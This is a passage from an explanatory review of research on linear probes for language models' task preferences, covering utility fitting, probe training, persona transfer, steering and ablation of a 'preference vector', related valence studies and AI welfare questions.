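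For the test set, by contrast, adding comparisons per task is more useful than adding tasks. A thousand tasks already make the correlation precise to within about 0.01, while more comparisons per task raise its ceiling. Two independent runs on the test tasks would be better still, because the correlation between them gives the reliability needed for the correction.

### Uneven noise from adaptive selection

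Adaptive selection tends to measure tasks at the extremes less accurately than the rest, but ridge regression gives every task the same weight, as if their utilities were equally accurate. Unbeaten tasks are measured least accurately, and because the regression squares errors, such outliers are especially influential.

One remedy is to weight each task by 1/(s² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of its utility. If SE² is 0.05 for a typical task and 0.17 for an extreme one, and s² is 0.20 as before, the extreme task gets about two-thirds of the typical task's weight. This correction is modest because most of the scatter comes from the probe rather than the measurement. Weighting becomes important only when some tasks have very few comparisons. A task with an SE² of 0.80, for example, would get a quarter of the typical task's weight.

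Gilg and colleagues do not report testing such weights. The fit also gives the standard errors, so anyone with the stored comparisons could train the probe with and without the weights and compare the results on the same test run.

### Training on the choices directly

A probe can also skip the fitted utilities. If a task's score is w·h, where h is its list of activations, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice:

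P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−w·(hx − hy))

The researcher then finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, which is a logistic regression on the difference between two sets of activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses this method on pairs of replies from preference datasets. It subtracts the activations of the rejected reply from those of the chosen one and labels the result 1, then adds a copy with the sign reversed and labels it 0. Without the reversed copies, every example would have the label 1, and a classifier could be right every time by predicting 1 regardless of the activations.

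Training the probe directly on the comparisons automatically accounts for differences in noise between tasks. A task with two comparisons contributes two results instead of one unreliable utility, and a task that won all its comparisons doesn't have to be assigned an extreme utility. Mazeika and colleagues appear to have trained their probe this way, since they used the same choices for it as for their ordinary utilities.

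Fitting utilities before training a probe has practical advantages. Ridge regression has an exact solution, which helps when a researcher wants to compare 20 layers and several tokens. The researcher can use the same utilities as targets for the model's activations and for a text encoder. Failures are also easier to diagnose. If a probe trained directly on choices does badly, the choices may not fit a single scale or the activations may not encode it, and the researcher needs a separate utility fit to distinguish the two. A researcher can also combine the approaches by training the probe on choices and testing it on utilities from an independent run.

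The closest comparison of the two kinds of training concerns human preferences. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained linear probes to predict which of two replies people preferred, using models that pass text through the same layers several times. One probe was trained on 32,000 pairs and the other on the 64,000 individual replies in those pairs. On one of the models, the first picked the preferred reply 61.9% of the time and the second 61.1%, a difference within sampling error. With activations from all four passes, the pair-trained probe's lead grew to 1.2 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. The probes also differed in regularisation, and the targets for the individual replies were not fitted utilities, so the result applies only loosely to probes trained on utilities. Nobody appears to have trained both kinds of probe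 on the same set of a model's own choices.

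## Testing whether a direction represents preference

A probe may predict Gemma's utilities by detecting only that a task is a mathematics problem, a kind of task Gemma likes, without detecting that Gemma favours it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* raises this objection to its own probe. Gilg and colleagues call a representation descriptive if it encodes a property of an object, for example that ice cream is cold, and evaluative if it encodes how favourable the object is to the model in its current context, for example that ice cream is good.

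A trained probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score rises as the activations move along it. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the preference vector and set three tests for it:

1. The probe should predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
2. Its score for a task should change when the model's preference for that task changes.
3. Adding the direction to the model's activations should change what the model chooses.

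A descriptive probe can predict well as long as the model keeps preferring the same kinds of task, so the correlations of 0.867 and 0.943 with the utilities of new tasks don't rule out that the probe is descriptive.

Gilg and colleagues also ran the probe on 500 true and 500 false claims. They either asked the model to state the claim or presented it as an answer the model had already given. True claims scored higher on average, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, a random true claim outscores a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen. This result is weak evidence of an evaluative representation. The difference would make sense if the models prefer to say true things, but a probe on the text encoder distinguished true claims from false ones about as well.

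### Changing what the model prefers

The post used prompts that gave Gemma a new like or dislike for one of eight subjects, including cheese, cats and rainy weather, with one prompt for and one against each. For every task, the author measured how much the prompt changed Gemma's chance of choosing that task and how much it changed the probe's score. The two changes correlated at 0.65 across all tasks and at 0.95 on tasks about the subject in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues used prompts such as "you adore cheese" and also report a correlation of about 0.95 on tasks about the prompt's subject. They found the same pattern on Qwen.

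A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach than it looks, because half the prompts push preferences up and half push them down. If the shifts in choice probability were spread evenly between 20 and 80 points in each direction, a score that registered only whether each shift was up or down would correlate with them at about 0.94. The result shows that the score moves the right way, but it is little evidence that the score moves by the right amount.

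As a harder test, the post therefore repeated the pairwise comparisons under each prompt and fitted new utilities. These correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones. The original probe, applied to activations recorded with the prompt present, gave predictions that correlated at 0.63 with the new utilities. A probe that had only learned which tasks Gemma usually prefers could not have predicted the new utilities this well.

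In another version, the prompt gave the model conflicting attitudes towards a task's topic and type. For example, the model might be told that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, then be given a mathematics problem about cheese. Across 48 such conditions, the change in score correlated with the change in behaviour at 0.88 on the tasks the prompts targeted. The most fine-grained test used ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which described the character as either fascinated or bored by something. The researchers ranked 50 tasks by how much this sentence changed their scores. The task that matched the interest ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, compared with 1 in 50 expected by chance.

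These tests also count against the idea that the probe only detects a coming refusal, since a task about cheese gives the model no reason to refuse. They do not fully exclude a descriptive explanation. Because the prompt is part of the text, a system that only detected nearby praise for cheese could also score cheese tasks higher. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they held the tasks fixed but not every descriptive feature of the context.

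### Reading the probe under other personas

Their comparison with the text encoder addresses this directly. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless rewrites on the same topics, added a reply that carried out each task, and recorded the probe's score at the end of the reply. They ran this once with no persona prompt, which they call the Assistant, and once with a prompt describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

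| Probe trained on | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder's output | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones under the Assistant persona, and the order reversed under the evil persona. The encoder still scored harmless tasks higher under the evil persona, but the gap shrank by about two-thirds, so the text of the conversation accounts for a good part of the shift. The reversal was also specific to this setup, since the probe's gap only narrowed when the researchers read it at the end of the user's turn or used Qwen.

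A broader test uses utilities fitted separately for each persona. If the probe always predicted what the Assistant would like, its predictions could correlate with another persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. For the evil persona, the Assistant's utilities correlate at −0.146, but the Assistant's probe, applied to activations recorded under that persona, reached +0.243. Noise in the Assistant's utilities cannot explain the difference, because their reliability is 0.94 and removing the noise would only move −0.146 to about −0.15.

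So the probe captures some of what the evil persona prefers, but a correlation of 0.243 explains only 6% of the variation. The result may also be fragile, because the earlier post found a correlation of −0.16 between the probe's predictions and the utilities of what appears to be the same character. The two studies used different tokens, layers and tasks, and Gilg and colleagues do not appear to explain the change of sign.

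They also trained a probe on each of seven personas (the Assistant and six others) and applied it to the rest. In all 42 combinations, the probe's predictions correlated with the second persona's utilities more strongly than the two personas' utilities correlated with each other. The average correlation for the probes was about 0.44. But the predictions were still strongly biased towards the persona used for training. Among the six personas other than the Assistant, they correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of that persona and at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations were used as input. In an abstract on the website of MATS, the research programme behind the project, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues describe the representation as "largely shared across personas". In the full paper they claim only that some preference information transfers, which fits these numbers better.

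Transfer to personas created by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, was mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the utility correlation for all eleven fine-tuned characters, though this result uses the best layer for each character. On Qwen, where the researchers fine-tuned a sadistic persona, the Assistant's probe scored 0.94 on the Assistant's own utilities but −0.10 on the sadist's. The sadist's probe scored 0.71 on its own persona's utilities and +0.05 on the Assistant's.

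Gilg and colleagues call this a near-null result. They do not appear to report the correlation between the two sets of utilities, which they used as the baseline for the prompted personas. If that correlation was strongly negative, −0.10 could still be an improvement, but a score that correlates this weakly with a persona's preferences is no use for measuring them.

### Paying for each persona

Under the cost formula given earlier, running the elicitation separately for each of seven personas costs about seven times as much as running it once, or slightly more if the persona prompt lengthens each question.

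To limit the number of full runs, Gilg and colleagues used the 500-task screening mentioned earlier, which covered the Assistant and 15 persona prompts. They grouped personas with similar utilities, treated those correlated above 0.75 as redundant, and kept representatives of different groups. They also measured Aura, a persona that believes it has subjective experience, and used it in place of a poet with similar preferences. They did full runs only for the Assistant and the final six personas.

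At 15 comparisons per task, measuring all 16 conditions on 6,000 tasks would take 720,000 pairs. The screening takes 60,000 pairs and the seven full runs take 315,000, which is about half as many in total. Screening can also be less precise than the final measurement because it only has to identify which personas differ. But noise makes personas look less alike. If both sets of utilities have a reliability of 0.90, a true correlation of 0.83 appears as 0.75, so some near-duplicates can pass the screening.

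The post's experiment with cheese prompts needed even less data. It measured how choice probabilities changed for six tasks written for each subject, which takes far fewer comparisons than fitting utilities to thousands of tasks.

A probe that worked under every persona would avoid most of this computation, because scoring a task takes one pass through the model. At present, a researcher must elicit some of a new persona's choices to know whether the probe's scores are accurate for it. Training on several personas makes accurate scores more likely. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation on an unseen persona rose from 0.49 when all the tasks came from one persona to 0.71 when they came from four.

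### Steering the choice

A probe could track every change in preference and still have no connection with how the model chooses. Steering tests for a causal effect by adding the direction to the activations while the model reads the two tasks. Let ŵ be the direction scaled to length 1, and N the average length of the activations at the chosen layer. The activations h at each token of one task become

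h + c · N · ŵ

and those of the other task become h − c · N · ŵ. At layer 23 of Gemma with c = 0.06, the model chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time, leaving out responses in which it made no choice. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

| Study and model | Probe layer | Pairs | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
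| Earlier post, Gemma | 31 of 62 | 300 borderline pairs | About 17 points |
| Gilg and colleagues, Gemma | 23 of 62 | 150 | From about 1% to 99% |
| Gilg and colleagues, Qwen pilot | 38 of 48 | 10 | 6 points |

The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference between the two Gemma results. When Gilg and colleagues steered at 20 layers, the effect was strong mainly from layer 17 to layer 26 and disappeared above layer 35. The probe predicts utilities best at layer 32, which is above the layers where steering works best. The researchers chose the range of c after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large does not depend on that choice.

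Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the direction from one task could make the model avoid that task every time, but adding the direction made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

Qwen is the main exception. Its probe predicts utilities better than Gemma's, yet steering at layer 38, the best of six layers tested, moved the choice by only 6 points. Ten pairs are too few to measure a small effect, but they make an effect as large as Gemma's very unlikely at that layer. Increasing c up to 2 did not consistently increase the effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering a single layer may work differently in Qwen because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes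 through only some of the model's components.

Steering may also have failed on Qwen because of which layers were tested. On Gemma, steering worked at layers between 27% and 42% of the way through the network. The six layers tested on Qwen were at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, all outside that range. The result shows that accurate prediction at a layer does not guarantee control there, but steering might still work at an untested layer of Qwen.

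### Removing the direction

Steering shows that a direction can change a choice, but the model may not normally use that direction to choose. To test this, Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations at every token:

h − (ŵ · h) ŵ

If the activations were the two numbers (3, 4) and the direction were (1, 0), removing the direction would leave (0, 4). Steering with c = 0.06 and an average length of 5 would give (3.3, 4).

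After the removal, Gemma's most common choice stayed the same for 98–99% of pairs, including when the researchers removed the vector at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. This is surprising if the vector carries the model's preferences. One possible reason is that the random directions removed more of the activations. The researchers matched the directions in length, but not in how far removing each one moved the activations.

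Gilg and colleagues think the computation behind a choice is spread over many directions, so the model can still choose without this one. In another experiment that supports this, they removed the vector from stored activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted utilities almost as well as the first on familiar topics, but not on unseen ones. The second direction also tracked the utilities of other personas nearly as well as the first (median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58, respectively). Testing whether the model needs this information would require removing several directions at once.

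*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between steering and removal in another task. Qwen3-4B moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried it to a good or bad square, and the researchers extracted the direction that separated the two outcomes. Adding this direction, at the size of its natural variation, changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. Announcing where the wind would blow changed 24% to 41% of moves. Removing the direction only reduced the difference between good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303.

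They then trained a copy of the model on the maze with rewards. Removing outcome directions at three layers reduced the effect of the announcements by 19%, compared with 2% in the original model. Removal can therefore detect when a model relies on a direction, which makes the null result on Gemma more informative.

The size of the push also matters. Li and colleagues limited theirs to sizes that occur naturally, whereas Gilg and colleagues set c as a share of the activations' length. Gemma's activations have 5,376 numbers per token, so their typical component along a random direction is about 1.4% of their length. A push of 6% is more than four times that. It is hard to judge how much of the 98-point swing reflects how Gemma ordinarily chooses without knowing how far apart liked and disliked tasks normally lie along the preference vector.

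### Preference or compliance

When a prompt gives the model a persona, following the prompt and acting on the persona's preferences usually lead to the same choice. The vector might therefore make the model comply with the prompt without representing what the model favours.

Gilg and colleagues' best evidence that the vector does more than increase obedience to the persona prompt comes from steering the evil persona on pairs of one harmful and one harmless task. If the vector only increased obedience, adding it to either task should push the model towards the harmful one. Instead, the model chose the harmless task when the researchers added the vector to that task. Steering also worked when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn, though the range of choice rates narrowed from 6–94% to about 10–90%. The probe also transferred to the fine-tuned Llama characters, whose conversations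 contained no persona prompt.

They add that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, so training did not reward it for detecting compliance. They accept that this is an argument about what is likely, not evidence, because compliance could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences.

These replies rule out the idea that the vector represents a general tendency to obey. A narrower version is still possible, in which the vector marks a task as the one the situation calls for. Adding such a mark to a harmless task would make even the evil persona choose it, and which task was marked would change with the persona. Gilg and colleagues also say that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a task stands out in the context.

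A researcher could order the model to do a task it dislikes, tell it in a separate prompt that it loves the task, and compare the probe's scores. If both prompts raised the score equally, the vector would be tracking what the model is supposed to do. If only the second prompt raised it, the evidence that the vector represents preference would be much stronger.

### Directions from judgements and emotions

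Other researchers have found similar directions without using choices between tasks. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. Steering along it changed how the model judged the tone of news headlines and how it chose between positive and negative words, but not how it chose between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

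The same direction also separated true from false statements about the order of the alphabet, and its correlation with a direction derived from those statements was 0.995. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis because it seems to encode both what is good and what the model agrees with. They measured stated judgements, and a model can support a statement without wanting to act on it. But if Gemma has a similar axis, the preference vector may partly measure general approval, which would explain why it separates true claims from false ones.

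Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion (described in Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). The main axis of variation among these directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open-weight models.

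Steering with the emotion directions also changed Claude's preferences, so the two kinds of measurement are connected, but the directions do not come from preferences. According to Williams, they also represent the emotions of the user and of fictional characters, so a strong reading may have nothing to do with what the model prefers.

Ren and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to that of Gilg and colleagues. As Williams explains, they showed models pairs of past conversations, asked which had made the model happier, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers. Probes on 12 open-weight models predicted 82.9% of these choices, while the fitted utilities predicted 84.6%. However, the choices are reports about feelings. The researchers also did not steer with the probe's direction, so its causal role is unknown.

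Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether an induced state affects a later choice. They built a direction from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states and applied it while a model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones". They then turned the steering off and asked the model to pick a zone. Even with identical text, five of seven models tended to pick the zone they had processed under positive steering. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two that showed no robust effect, although Gilg and colleagues could control almost all its task choices with steering. The two experiments used different directions and steered at different times, so a null result with one direction is weak evidence about another in the same model.

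### Relevance to welfare

Gilg and colleagues did this work partly because of questions about AI welfare. On some theories, evaluative representations are necessary, though not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. According to the earlier post, many philosophers also see desires as evaluative representations that drive behaviour, so these representations would matter if agency can give a being moral status without feelings. Gilg and colleagues did not test for consciousness and do not claim that language models have experiences that feel good or bad. They also suggest that personas are more likely than models to be welfare subjects, because a welfare subject seems to need broadly consistent preferences.

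Williams considers the steering result the strongest evidence so far that a language model compares options on a common internal scale that drives its choices, though he notes that the removal test and the Qwen result limit this finding. He considers such a scale only weak evidence of anything like pleasure or displeasure, since a calm chess player can follow the changing value of a position without feeling better or worse.
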